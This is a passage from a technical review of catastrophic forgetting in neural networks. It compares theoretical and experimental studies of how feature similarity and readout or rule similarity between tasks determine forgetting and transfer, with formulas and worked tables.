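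- **V in between.** The student does both. It turns the specialised unit part of the way towards the second teacher and uses the idle unit to make up the difference. Together the two units solve B, but A's head still reads from the specialised unit, which no longer matches the first teacher.

Gradient descent produces the compromise because it moves in the direction that reduces the error on B fastest. Adjusting a unit that already partly matches the second teacher reduces that error immediately, so training changes that unit even though an unused one could learn to match the teacher fully without worsening performance on A.

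Lee and colleagues support this account with the same kind of equations as in the 2021 study. Just after the switch, the more similar the teachers are, the faster the specialised unit changes in size and the more slowly the idle unit grows. They also calculated the error on A if the specialised unit took on the second teacher's weights completely, and found that it falls as V rises. So the tendency to reuse the unit increases with similarity, while the error on A that reuse would cause decreases. If the damage is roughly the product of the two, it must be low at both ends of the similarity scale and highest in the middle. The smallest case has the same structure, with overlap in place of the tendency and the remaining error on B in place of the error on A.

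Real image tasks have no teacher network whose weights can be compared with the student's, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the test error rose when they silenced a hidden unit, and called this the unit's importance. They trained networks with eight hidden units on task A, which used two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then trained them on task B, a blend of A and a task with two other classes. After A, one or two units were far more important than the rest. The more of A that B contained, the more important those same units were for B. Individual runs varied widely, but the trend appeared in the average of 200 runs and, broadly, in every decile of their distribution.

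This is weaker evidence than the teacher-student result, because the blend again contains old data, which would keep the old units important even without any preference for reuse. A more convincing test is to discourage reuse and see whether the peak disappears. Elastic weight consolidation, a common method against forgetting, penalises changes to weights in proportion to their importance for earlier tasks. As Lee and colleagues strengthened this penalty in the teacher-student model, forgetting generally fell. At the strongest setting, the error curves for almost all values of V merged, so similarity could predict little. The penalty had discouraged reuse so strongly that the student learned the second teacher with its idle unit at almost every value of V.

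Tasks of middling similarity remained the hardest even when the network replayed an example from A at every training step on B. In that range, resetting the network to random weights and training it on both tasks gave better results on both than continuing from the weights learned on A, because the half-matching unit was a worse starting point.

The explanation requires some units to specialise and others to stay free. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in their models under several activation functions, sizes and noise levels, but they expect the explanation to fail where units don't specialise. They also suggest, but didn't test, that the same trade-off might occur in larger networks between groups of units instead of single ones.

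### Spare weights change the shape of the curve

Forgetting can also peak at intermediate similarity in linear regression, which has no hidden units to reuse. Evron and colleagues proved that worst-case forgetting is highest at intermediate angles between tasks (see the previous section). With one unit-length input per task, the worst angle is exactly 45°.

Suppose some weights of length 1 solve both tasks, and the inputs a and b are at an angle θ. Learning A recovers the part of these weights that lies along a. The part still missing is perpendicular to a and has a length of at most 1, so the error it causes on b is at most sin θ. Correcting that error moves the output on a by a further factor of cos θ. The squared error on A is therefore at most

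cos²θ · sin²θ

The curve is zero at 0° and 90° and peaks at 0.25 at 45°. It assumes the most harmful labels at each angle, so forgetting may be much lower for a particular pair of tasks at 45°.

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that the peak depends on how many more weights the model has than it needs. They again use linear regression, but keep the labels fixed and make task B by applying a random rotation to task A's inputs within a randomly chosen subspace. They measure dissimilarity by α, the fraction of dimensions rotated, so the tasks are identical at α = 0 and task B is a completely random rotation of A at α = 1.

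With far more weights than independent examples, their formula for worst-case forgetting, averaged over rotations, reduces to

α²(1 − α)²

on a scale where 1 is the error of an untrained model in the worst case. The smallest case leads to the same result. When there are very many dimensions, a random rotation of a fraction α of them leaves the share 1 − α of an input's squared length in place and turns the rest almost perpendicular to its old direction. The overlap between the old and new inputs is then c = 1 − α. Putting this into the equal-label formula c²(1 − c)² gives α²(1 − α)², with its peak of 0.0625 at the halfway point. Adding more weights doesn't remove this peak, so a larger model isn't a complete cure for forgetting.

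When there are only as many weights as independent examples, worst-case forgetting is 2α, so it rises linearly with α and has no peak. Only one set of weights then solves B, and training on B replaces the old weights with that set, so forgetting depends only on how far apart the two solutions are. For rotated tasks, the average squared distance between them is 2α times the squared length of the weights.

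Between these extremes, the full formula shows how much capacity the model needs before tasks of middling similarity interfere most. The values below use that formula but omit a correction that vanishes in large models.

| Weights per independent example | Forgetting, half the dimensions rotated | Forgetting, all dimensions rotated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.119 |
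| 20 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.010 |

Even with ten times as many weights as examples, the most dissimilar task still causes almost twice as much forgetting as the half-rotated one. The two are about level at twenty times, and intermediate similarity clearly becomes the worst case only above that ratio. Extra weights help unrelated tasks most, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Goldfarb and colleagues use this to reconcile their result with that of Evron and colleagues. In two dimensions, a random rotation leaves two single inputs about 45° apart on average, which is the angle at which Evron and colleagues found the most forgetting. In thousands of dimensions, it leaves them close to 90° apart, where forgetting vanishes. A completely random task is therefore moderately similar to the original for a small model but unrelated to it for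 a large one.

Neural networks showed a weaker version of this result. Goldfarb and colleagues shuffled the pixels in a central square of each handwritten digit and varied the square from nothing to the full 28 by 28 pixels. A network with layers 400 units wide forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across, or between a third and three quarters of the image. The same was true of handwritten letters. With only 20 units for digits and 40 for letters, the peak flattened, and partly shuffled tasks were about as hard as fully shuffled ones. These tasks contain no blended old data, so rehearsal can't explain the peak. They are therefore cleaner evidence for it than the mixup experiments, though shuffled pixels are an unusual kind of dissimilarity.

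Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that the number of weights in a linear model is not equivalent to the width of a deep network. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the width of their image networks, changing the number of weights roughly tenfold, and forgetting between two halves of CIFAR-10 hardly changed. They tested only that level of similarity, so they couldn't see whether the curve of forgetting against similarity changed shape. But the result suggests that counting weights isn't enough to determine which curve a practical network follows.

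### Changing the answers while the inputs stay alike

The curve changes again if the inputs keep the same distribution and only the correct answers vary. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) studies linear models in which every task draws fresh random inputs from one distribution. Each task has its own true weights, and the dissimilarity of two tasks is the squared distance D between their weights. The paper measures error on new inputs, so forgetting can be negative if learning B improves the model's performance on A.

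For two tasks with n examples each, p weights (more than n) and no noise in the labels, expected forgetting is

(n/p) · D − (n/p)(1 − n/p) · ‖w₁‖²

where ‖w₁‖ is the length of A's true weights. Everything except D stays fixed when the tasks become less similar, so forgetting rises in a straight line. Suppose there are half as many examples as weights and both sets of true weights have length 1.

| True weights of A and B | D | Forgetting of A | Average final error on A and B |
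|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Perpendicular | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Opposite | 4 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

When the tasks are identical, B supplies more examples and the error on A falls. The worst case is at the other end of the scale, where the correct answer to every input in B is the opposite of the one in A. Lin and colleagues suggest that this explains the peak other researchers found. Tasks with opposite answers rely on the same features, so a scale based on shared features would rate them as partly similar, although they do more harm than tasks that share nothing. This explanation is plausible for tasks whose labels conflict, but it can't account for the peak in Goldfarb's rotated tasks, where the labels never change and, with enough spare weights, one set of weights almost always solves both.

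Lin and colleagues tested the two-task prediction on handwritten digits. Task A asked whether a digit was one of 0 to 4, and task B asked the same about a second set of digits. Forgetting fell as the two sets shared more digits. When they shared none, B's set was 5 to 9, so the correct answer flipped for every image. The experiment therefore compared tasks that agree with tasks that contradict each other, and it did not include unrelated tasks.

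With more than two tasks in Lin and colleagues' linear model, the average final error over all tasks always falls as any pair becomes more similar, but forgetting can rise. Their example has four tasks, in which tasks 1 and 2 use the same features and tasks 3 and 4 use none of these. If tasks 1 and 2 become less similar while every other distance between tasks stays the same, forgetting can go down.

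This drop in forgetting is not an improvement. Suppose again that there are half as many examples as weights. Increasing the squared distance D between tasks 1 and 2 by 1 raises the final errors on the two tasks by 0.1875 in total. It also raises the error on task 2 right after the model learns it by 0.25, because learning task 1 first was worse preparation. Forgetting is the final error minus that earlier error, so total forgetting falls by 0.0625. The model ends up worse on both tasks but scores better on forgetting because it learned task 2 less well initially.

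Their formula predicts this only when the number of examples exceeds about 38% of the number of weights. Below that, forgetting increases with the distance between tasks 1 and 2, as one would expect. Lin and colleagues also built a four-task version from handwritten digits and trained a convolutional network on it. Forgetting rose as the first two tasks shared more digits, in line with the surprising part of the prediction, though the averages come from only three runs.

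*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, October 2026) extends this kind of analysis beyond linear regression. It covers learners that see each example only once and have convex loss functions, which means the loss never rises along a straight path to the best weights. Dissimilarity is again the squared distance between the tasks' best weights, and forgetting is how much further the learner ends up from A's best weights. In every version of the paper's upper bound on forgetting, a greater distance between tasks either raises the bound or leaves it unchanged.

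For two tasks with strongly convex losses and enough data, the bound is

forgetting of A ≤ (2 + q) · D + V

where q is a number below 1 that shrinks as the amount of data grows, and V comes from the randomness of the training steps. If the learner reached the best weights for each task exactly, forgetting by this definition would be D, so the bound is at least twice too high in that case. It also can't register B helping A, since it never falls below zero. Cao and colleagues themselves point out that an upper bound doesn't capture the rises and falls that others have reported. They report that experiments with small networks on CIFAR-100 and shuffled digits follow the trends in their theory. The steady rise in the bound is compatible with a peak in actual forgetting underneath it.

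There is a simpler reason to expect a steady rise in their strongly convex case. Such a loss has exactly one best set of weights, so enough training on B brings the learner to those weights wherever it started. The same happens in Goldfarb's model when there are no spare weights, and in Lin's when examples outnumber weights. In all three cases, training on B determines every weight, and forgetting grows with the distance between the two tasks' solutions.

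### What each comparison held fixed

Most of the apparent contradictions come from different choices about what "less similar" changes.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | When forgetting was worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues, blended images | Inputs and labels together | The network as trained on A | Partial blend, near one end of the scale |
| Lee and colleagues | The second teacher's hidden weights | Input distribution, separate heads | Middling similarity |
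| Evron and colleagues | Angle between the tasks' inputs | A shared solution of limited size | 45° (upper limit) |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Share of input dimensions rotated | Labels | Halfway with many spare weights, fully rotated with few |
| Lin and colleagues, two tasks | True weights | Input distribution, amount of data | Opposite answers |
| Cao and colleagues | Distance between best weights | Type of loss, amount of data | Furthest apart (upper limit) |

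Forgetting peaks at middling similarity when lowering the similarity both weakens the link between tasks A and B and makes what B requires of that link less compatible with A. The peak also requires spare weights or idle units, because without them even an unrelated task overwrites everything. In Lin's two-task model, the inputs stay equally linked and only the answers drift apart, so forgetting keeps rising as similarity falls. A figure such as "60% similar" therefore can't be used to predict forgetting unless we also know what the percentage measures and how much room the network has.

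One null result doesn't fit anywhere in the table. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis that appeared online in August 2026, looked for the effect in agents that learn by trial and error. The agents had to reach a goal on a graph in as few steps as possible, then learn a second graph task whose similarity to the first varied. Over a hundred trials, forgetting fluctuated widely and similarity had no statistically significant effect on its own, though there were hints that it might matter in combination with task complexity.

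This is weak evidence against a peak. The similarity scores were unevenly spread, which makes a curve hard to detect, and the agents used tabular Q-learning rather than neural networks. Tabular Q-learning keeps a table with a separate entry for the value of each action in each situation. Updating one entry doesn't change the others, so the second task can interfere with the first only in situations that both tasks visit. The features of any two entries overlap either completely or not at all, so the partial overlap that causes interference in the other studies can't occur within a single update.

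## Feature similarity and readout similarity varied separately

Two tasks can need the same features but different readouts, or the reverse, and a single similarity scale can give both pairs the same score. Lee and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two examples. In the first, a network learns to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and then into small (0 to 4) and large (5 to 9). Features that identify the digit serve both tasks, but the readout has to change. In the second, a network learns to count blue squares and then red circles. It needs new features, but the readout can still add up whatever the features detect. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction for human memory, plotting transfer and interference between learned lists against stimulus similarity and response similarity on a three-dimensional graph. Arnould, in *transfer and retroaction surface*, traces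 this graph to a 1949 paper by Osgood.

### Two teachers and a separate head for each task

Lee and colleagues first varied only the features, using the small networks from the previous section, with one hidden unit in each teacher and two in the student. Forgetting again peaked at partial overlap, but the overlap also affected its timing. With perpendicular teachers, the student's error on A stayed flat for a while after the switch and then rose. With identical teachers, it rose quickly and then settled at a fairly low level. Even repeating the same task causes temporary forgetting here, probably because the student gets a new, untrained head at the switch. Its first outputs on B are wrong, and correcting them changes the feature weights as well as the head.

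The effect of similarity on transfer reversed over time. Just after the switch, students whose two teachers were more similar improved faster on B. Later, all the students stopped improving for a while, and only those with nearly perpendicular teachers went on to learn B fully. A student starting from random weights would also have learned B fully, so learning a similar task first made B harder to learn.

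These patterns also depended on the activation function and on when the student switched tasks. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity only briefly. After that, greater similarity always meant less forgetting. When the student switched tasks before it had mastered A, the most similar pair no longer produced the fastest initial forgetting.

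A teacher with one hidden unit has only one readout weight, which leaves almost nothing to compare, so Lee and colleagues varied readout similarity in networks with hundreds of hidden units and 15 inputs. They defined feature similarity as the overlap between the teachers' hidden weights, and readout similarity as the dot product of their readout weights. The equations for this case were too hard to analyse, so they ran simulations with both similarities ranging from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over 50 runs for each pair of similarity values.

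They scored forgetting in three ways: how fast the error on A rose in the first 20 steps after the switch, the highest level it reached, and its level late in training.

| Score | Least forgetting | Most forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate | Low readout similarity | High readout similarity |
| Maximum | Unrelated features, identical readouts | Very similar but not identical tasks |
| Long run | Identical features and readouts | Moderate similarity overall |

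Which task pairs look safe depends on the score. When two tasks are very similar, training on B can cause a large error on A that further training on B mostly repairs, so the pair looks harmful only if training stops early. The long-run score can also change with more training. In one run with identical features, forgetting set in again after about two million steps, and Lee and colleagues had to adjust how they calculated the score.

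For a fixed total of the two similarities, forgetting was worst when they were about equal. The student therefore forgot less on a pair with identical features and unrelated readouts than on a pair that was half similar in both. This is plausible because each task has its own head. In the odd/even example, the student can keep its digit features and learn the new rule in the new head, leaving the old head intact.

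Readout similarity affected transfer even when the teachers' features were identical, although the student discarded its old head for the second task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first task's readout influences which features the student learns. In an extreme case, the first teacher has two hidden units but ignores one of them. The student never learns that unit's feature, and has to learn it from scratch if the second teacher uses both. The student's feature weights moved further during training on the second task when the readouts were less alike, which supports this explanation.

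### One set of weights for both tasks

Hiratani gives a linear student a single set of weights for both tasks, so learning B can overwrite the rule for A directly.

Each example is generated from a short list of hidden causes, s, such as the size and ripeness of a fruit in a photograph. In task A, one random matrix turns the causes into the input, x = P₁s, and another turns them into the correct answer, y = Q₁s. Task B uses P₂ and Q₂ instead. The student receives only x and y. The feature correlation ρ_a is the correlation between the entries of P₁ and P₂, and the readout correlation ρ_b is the correlation between the entries of Q₁ and Q₂. When ρ_a = 1 and ρ_b = 0, the same causes produce the same inputs in both tasks but different correct answers. When ρ_a = 0 and ρ_b = 1, they produce different inputs but the same correct answers.

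Suppose that there are far more input dimensions than hidden causes. Each cause then has its own direction in the input space, nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other causes. The direction of a cause in task A has a cosine of about ρ_a with the direction of the same cause in task B. The formulas follow in four steps:

1. After training on A, the student answers A's inputs correctly, with Q₁s.
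2. B's inputs activate the same weights at only ρ_a times the strength, so the student outputs ρ_aQ₁s where the correct answer is Q₂s.
3. The average squared error on B is therefore 1 − 2ρ_aρ_b + ρ_a², on a scale where an untrained student has an error of 1.
4. Training on B removes this error, but the correction also changes the outputs on A's inputs, at ρ_a times the strength. The squared error on A is then ρ_a² times the error in step 3.

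Transfer and retention are the amounts by which these errors fall below 1:

transfer = ρ_a(2ρ_b − ρ_a)

retention = 1 − ρ_a²(ρ_a² − 2ρ_aρ_b + 1)

The smallest case, with one input per task, gives the same formulas. Its error on B was (y2 − y1c)², which equals 1 − 2c·y1y2 + c² when the labels are +1 or −1. If the labels are random with correlation ρ_b, the average of y1y2 is ρ_b. Replacing c with ρ_a then gives the error in step 3. For example, labels with a correlation of 0.3 agree 65% of the time. At an overlap of 0.8, the squared error on B is 0.04 when they agree and 3.24 when they don't, which averages 1.16. Hiratani's model amounts to many copies of the smallest case, one for each hidden cause.

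The two correlations add up to 1.1 in every row of this table:

| Feature correlation ρ_a | Readout correlation ρ_b | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.16 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Averaging the two similarities would give all four pairs the same score. But in the first row the student keeps almost everything it learned about A and gets a useful head start on B, while in the last row it ends up worse at A than before any training.

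In Lee's grid, forgetting was worst when the two similarities were equal, but here it keeps growing as feature similarity makes up more of the total. The output layer is probably the main reason for the difference. For example, a network with a single output might learn the odd/even task and then the small/large task, with +1 meaning "even" in the first and "small" in the second. The correct answers agree on six of the ten digits (0, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9), so their correlation is 0.2. The inputs are identical, so ρ_a = 1, and both transfer and retention are −0.6. With a separate head for each task, the network could have kept both rules.

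### What follows from the formulas

In this model, a higher readout correlation never hurts, and it improves both scores whenever the features overlap. A higher feature correlation can help or hurt. For a fixed ρ_b, transfer is highest when ρ_a equals ρ_b and becomes negative once ρ_a exceeds 2ρ_b. The more B's inputs resemble A's, the more strongly the student responds with the outputs it learned for A, and when ρ_a is above 2ρ_b, those outputs are worse than no response.

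The formulas also link transfer to forgetting, which is 1 minus retention here:

forgetting = ρ_a² × (1 − transfer)

Among task pairs with the same feature correlation, those with better transfer always have less forgetting. When feature correlation varies, a pair can have better transfer to task B and still have more forgetting of task A. For example, a pair with ρ_a = 0.8 and ρ_b = 0.5 has a transfer of 0.16 and forgetting of 0.54, while a pair with unrelated features has no transfer and no forgetting.

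The familiar peak in forgetting at intermediate feature similarity appears only when ρ_b is above about 0.94. Below that, forgetting rises steadily with ρ_a. With identical readouts, the peak is only 0.0625, as in the smallest case, while forgetting is 0.74 for the pair in the table with ρ_a = 0.8 and ρ_b = 0.3. In a network with shared weights, differing readouts can therefore cause far more forgetting than partial overlap between the features.

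Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, had already found a similar asymmetry in a linear model, using different definitions of similarity. They measured input similarity by the share of input dimensions that both tasks use, and teacher similarity by the cosine between the two teachers' weights. The student retained task A best when the inputs overlapped little and the teachers' weights were similar. They also observed what they call overshoot: the error on A jumps after the switch to task B, then partly recovers as training on B continues. This resembles the gap between maximum and long-run forgetting in Lee's grid.

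The values of ρ_a and ρ_b are unknown for real data sets. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, extend the model to many tasks and estimate the similarity of image tasks from transfer, measured before any training on the second task. If ρ_b is 1, transfer equals ρ_a(2 − ρ_a), which can be solved for ρ_a. But a single transfer score can't determine two unknowns. A pair with ρ_a = 0.3 and ρ_b = 0.8 has a transfer of 0.39, for which this method would give an estimated feature correlation of 0.22.

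### A test on handwritten digits

Hiratani tested the predictions by training all the weights of a network with 1,500 hidden ReLU units on a version of permuted MNIST. Instead of the usual label, each digit had a four-bit code (1001 for a nine), which a random matrix turned into ten target numbers. Hiratani lowered feature similarity by shuffling more of the pixels and lowered readout similarity by redrawing more entries of the matrix.

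The network's results matched the main predictions. With the same images and a completely new matrix, transfer and retention were both below zero. With shuffled images and the same matrix, retention was high and transfer was about zero. At a readout similarity of about 0.5, transfer first rose and then fell as the images became more alike.

When the readouts were nearly identical, the peak in forgetting was visible after ten passes through B's data but had disappeared after a hundred. The difference between changing the images and changing the answers was present at both points.

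This is good evidence that the asymmetry doesn't depend on the student being linear. It is weaker evidence about ordinary tasks, because the test shares the model's main assumption that a few hidden causes determine the answers. The result also suggests that standard permuted MNIST is a poor measure of how severe forgetting can be. Shuffling pixels changes the inputs but not the mapping from digits to labels, and this kind of change is relatively harmless in Hiratani's theory.

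Korte and colleagues compared the two kinds of change by letting a teacher network's weights drift in only some layers. The student forgot more when the teacher's output weights drifted than when the earlier layers did. Korte and colleagues describe this as consistent with Lee's results, but it fits Hiratani's better, because in Lee's grid forgetting was initially fastest for the pairs with the most similar readouts. The comparison between layers also depends on how equal drift is defined.

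### How the learning method changes the effect of similarity

The formulas above describe ordinary training. Hiratani also analyzed two common methods for reducing forgetting, and both change how much similarity matters.

The first is activity gating, which switches off some of the inputs. If each task uses its own random selection, with a fraction α of the inputs active, two tasks share fewer active inputs. The formulas stay the same except that αρ_a replaces ρ_a. Gating therefore works like a reduction in feature similarity, and whether that is worth having depends on the readouts. The table shows the effect of keeping 37.5% of the inputs active:

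| ρ_a | ρ_b | Transfer, no gating | Transfer, gating | Retention, no gating | Retention, gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.16 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Transfer and retention both improve for the first pair. For the second, transfer falls by more than half, while retention, which was already high, improves slightly.

The right amount of gating depends on how similar the tasks are, so Hiratani proposes measuring their similarity. At the start of B, the method measures the student's performance on the new task using A's selection of inputs. The better the student performs compared with an untrained one, the more of that selection the method keeps. If the student performs no better, the method draws a completely new selection. This adaptive version improved average transfer over random gating and reduced retention relatively little. It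 makes practical use of a similarity measure available before training on B, although it needs some labelled examples from B.

The second method penalises changes to the weights. If the penalty treats all changes alike, making it strong enough to protect old tasks also stops the student from learning new ones properly. The alternative is to penalise a change only to the extent that it alters the outputs on A's inputs. Hiratani calls this regularisation in the Fisher information metric, after the matrix that measures how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weights.

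With the Fisher penalty, retention is close to 1 whatever the readout correlation, as long as the features are not too similar. Transfer is the same as in ordinary training. For the pair with ρ_a = 0.8 and ρ_b = 0.3, retention would rise from 0.26 to almost 1, while transfer would still be −0.16. The student does this by learning B through the parts of B's inputs that are perpendicular to A's. This requires the number of hidden causes to be much smaller than the number of input dimensions times (1 − ρ_a²). Hiratani's simulations used 30 causes and 3,000 dimensions, so the product is 1,080 at ρ_a = 0.8, far more than 30, but only about 60 at ρ_a = 0.99. When the features are identical, B's inputs have no perpendicular part, so protecting A means learning B less well.

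The full Fisher matrix is too large to compute for most networks, so elastic weight consolidation uses only its diagonal, which treats each weight separately. In the linear model, this approximation protected A much less reliably than the full matrix did. In the digit experiment, it performed nearly as well as a fuller version that kept the interactions within each layer. Hiratani suggests this is because few hidden units are active at once.

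Task similarity alone is not enough to predict forgetting, because its effect depends on the training method. Under ordinary training, ρ_a and ρ_b determine how much Hiratani's student forgets. Under an effective Fisher penalty, forgetting hardly varies with either, although transfer still depends on both.

### Agreement feature by feature

A single readout similarity can hide differences between features, since two tasks may use one feature in the same way and another in opposite ways. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's contribution to a task as the average product of the feature's activity and the correct answer. This contribution is positive if the feature tends to be active when the answer is positive, negative if it tends to be active when the answer is negative, and near zero if the feature is uninformative.

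Their toy model stores 80 features in 20 dimensions, so many features have to overlap. Training can rotate, lengthen or shorten each feature's vector. Every task has its own five readouts, which stay fixed once training moves on to the next task. As in Lee's networks, later tasks can therefore harm performance on task A only by changing the features.

Masip and colleagues derive a best case and a worst case from the training equations. In the best case, task B never activates task A's features, so training on B doesn't change their vectors. In the worst case, B activates the same features but requires them to contribute in the opposite direction, which puts the most pressure on the vectors to change. Masip and colleagues also highlight features that are active in B but uninformative, because nothing in B's training preserves them.

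Something like the harmful cases seems to arise in real image networks. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. They used a separate tool to identify its features. The most important features for each task stayed active during later tasks, but their contributions changed substantially. The main exception was the first two tasks, dogs versus trucks and cats versus cars, where the contributions were closely aligned. The first task was also the only one whose accuracy recovered when they rebuilt its readout to match the changed features. They treat these results as preliminary because the experiment was small and the tool only approximates the network's features.

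The toy model experiment varies two quantities over a sequence of five tasks. Feature overlap is the extent to which the tasks activate the same features. Contribution alignment measures how similarly the shared features contribute to the tasks, from 0 (in opposite directions) to 1 (identically). At 0.5, a feature that matters for one task is uninformative for the other. Forgetting is the share of the original performance that the network lost, averaged over the earlier tasks.

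Forgetting was close to zero at every alignment when the features did not overlap. Hiratani's formula also gives zero forgetting at ρ_a = 0 for any readout correlation. Forgetting grew substantially with overlap, as in Hiratani's model unless the readouts are nearly identical. The results differ from Hiratani's when the features overlap completely. The table extends Hiratani's formula to a readout correlation of −1 for opposite answers. Its two columns use different scales, so only the order within each can be compared.

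| How the tasks use the shared features | Forgetting, Masip and colleagues | Forgetting, Hiratani's formula |
|---|---|---|
| In opposite ways | 0.33 | 4 |
| In unrelated ways | 0.36 | 2 |
| In the same way | 0.21 | 0 |

In Hiratani's model, opposite readouts cause twice as much forgetting as unrelated ones, but in the toy model they cause about the same amount. Masip and colleagues conclude that forgetting is greatest for uninformative features, but a gap of 0.03 between averages of five runs is too small to establish that order. The more reliable finding is that opposite answers are not clearly worse than unrelated ones. This is plausible when each task has its own readouts, because the network can then learn task B's opposite rule in B's readouts without replacing A's.

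The other disagreement is in the last row, where the tasks used identical features in identical ways but the network still lost 21% of its performance. Masip and colleagues recovered almost all of that loss by fitting new readouts to the final features, so the features still held the information. Training on similar tasks had made the feature vectors about 44% longer, and A's old readouts, set for the shorter vectors, gave answers on the wrong scale. This can't happen in Hiratani's model, because the features are fixed and training on B doesn't change a student that already answers B correctly.

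With opposite contributions, by contrast, new readouts still left a loss of 0.16, about half the original 0.33. Masip and colleagues think conflicting tasks rearrange the crowded features so that a linear readout can no longer separate them cleanly. Hiratani's model assumes far more input dimensions than hidden causes, so its features aren't crowded in this way. The two models therefore differ in their readouts, in whether the features can change and in how crowded the features are. Repeating the toy experiment with one shared readout would show how much of the disagreement comes from the readouts alone.

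## Rule similarity and relevant-feature similarity computed from data

Researchers can't calculate Hiratani's ρ_a and ρ_b for real data. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, propose measures that require only the training examples of two tasks and a network with random weights. They call these measures order parameters, a physics term for a few numbers that summarise a system with a huge number of parts. For very wide networks with one shared readout, the amount of forgetting is twice the difference between two of the measures.

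This result describes an idealised learner that fits each task's training examples exactly while changing its weights as little as possible. Very wide networks tend to train lazily, so Shan and colleagues fix the hidden weights at random values and train only the readout. Forgetting is the squared error on A's training examples after learning B, divided by the sum of A's squared labels. It is 0 right after the network learns A, and would be 1 for a network that always outputs zero.

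### Calculating the measures

Suppose each task has m training examples and the last hidden layer has N units. The matrix X₁ holds the features of task A's examples, one row per example, and Y₁ lists their labels. X₂ and Y₂ hold the features and labels for task B. All the measures are computed from X₁, Y₁, X₂ and Y₂.

| Symbol | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| P₁, P₂ | Pᵢ = Xᵢᵀ(XᵢXᵢᵀ)⁻¹Xᵢ | Projection: keeps the part of a vector that lies in task i's feature subspace and removes the rest |
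| V₁, V₂ | Vᵢ = √N · Xᵢᵀ(XᵢXᵢᵀ)⁻¹Yᵢ / ‖Yᵢ‖ | Rule vector: the readout the network would learn from task i alone, rescaled |
| P₁₂ | (P₂X₁ᵀX₁P₂ + P₁X₂ᵀX₂P₁) / 2N | The features of each task as seen from the other's subspace, averaged over both directions |
| γ_feature | Tr(P₁P₂) / m | Feature similarity: the overlap of the two subspaces |
| γ_RF | V₂ᵀP₁₂V₂ | Relevant-feature similarity: how much the rule vectors rely on shared features |
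| γ_rule | V₂ᵀP₁₂V₁ | Rule similarity: how far the rule vectors agree along shared features |

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. γ_feature equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which is also Störk's measure. It depends only on the features, while the other two also depend on the labels.

The reason the measures predict forgetting is easiest to see from the network's outputs on A's inputs. When the network learns B with the smallest possible change, B's rule replaces the part of A's rule that lies in B's feature subspace, and the rest of A's rule stays as it was. Let u be the outputs that B's rule alone gives on A's inputs, and let v be the outputs that came from the overwritten part of A's rule, both divided by ‖Y₁‖. Learning B removes v and adds u, so

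forgetting = ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u · v

Shan and colleagues assume that the tasks are symmetric, meaning that swapping A and B leaves each term unchanged. Then γ_RF is the average of ‖u‖² and ‖v‖², and γ_rule is u · v, which gives their law:

forgetting = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

The difference in brackets is the conflict between the tasks. The smallest case has one unit-length input per task and an overlap of c = 0.5. B's rule is then y2b, which gives an output of 0.5y2 on a. The part of A's rule that lies along b is 0.5y1b, which gives 0.25y1 on a. The table uses y1 = 1.

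| | Equal labels | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| v | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| γ_feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| γ_RF = (u² + v²)/2 | 0.15625 | 0.15625 |
| γ_rule = uv | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Forgetting = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

Both results match the earlier formula c²(y2 − y1c)². Changing B's label makes forgetting nine times as large without affecting γ_feature or γ_RF.

When both tasks use the same inputs, γ_RF is 1 and γ_rule is the cosine between the two lists of labels. For example, if the tasks are sorting digits into odd and even and then into small and large, and the digits are equally common, γ_rule is 0.2 and forgetting is 2(1 − 0.2) = 1.6. This is equivalent to the retention of −0.6 from Hiratani's formula.

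Conflict is high when the tasks share relevant features but use them differently. It is low when the tasks use the same features in the same way, so that γ_RF and γ_rule are both high, or when they rely on different features, so that both measures are near zero.

In the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025) rewrite the measures using only dot products between the features of pairs of examples, which avoids building the large matrices in the table. For an infinitely wide network, a formula gives these dot products layer by layer from the angle between the two inputs. The measures can therefore be computed before any training, but they depend on the network's depth and type of hidden unit. They require A's examples and labels, which a continual learner may no longer have.

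The exact expression for forgetting, ‖u − v‖², isn't new. Shan and colleagues note that their theory agrees with that of Doan and colleagues when the penalty on weight changes is very strong. Shan and colleagues add the split into one term for relevant features and one for rules.

### Three meanings of feature and rule similarity

The numbers that Lee, Hiratani and Shan use for features and for readouts or rules aren't interchangeable.

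| | Feature similarity | Readout or rule similarity | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Overlap between the two teachers' hidden weights | Dot product of the two teachers' readout weights | The experimenter sets them |
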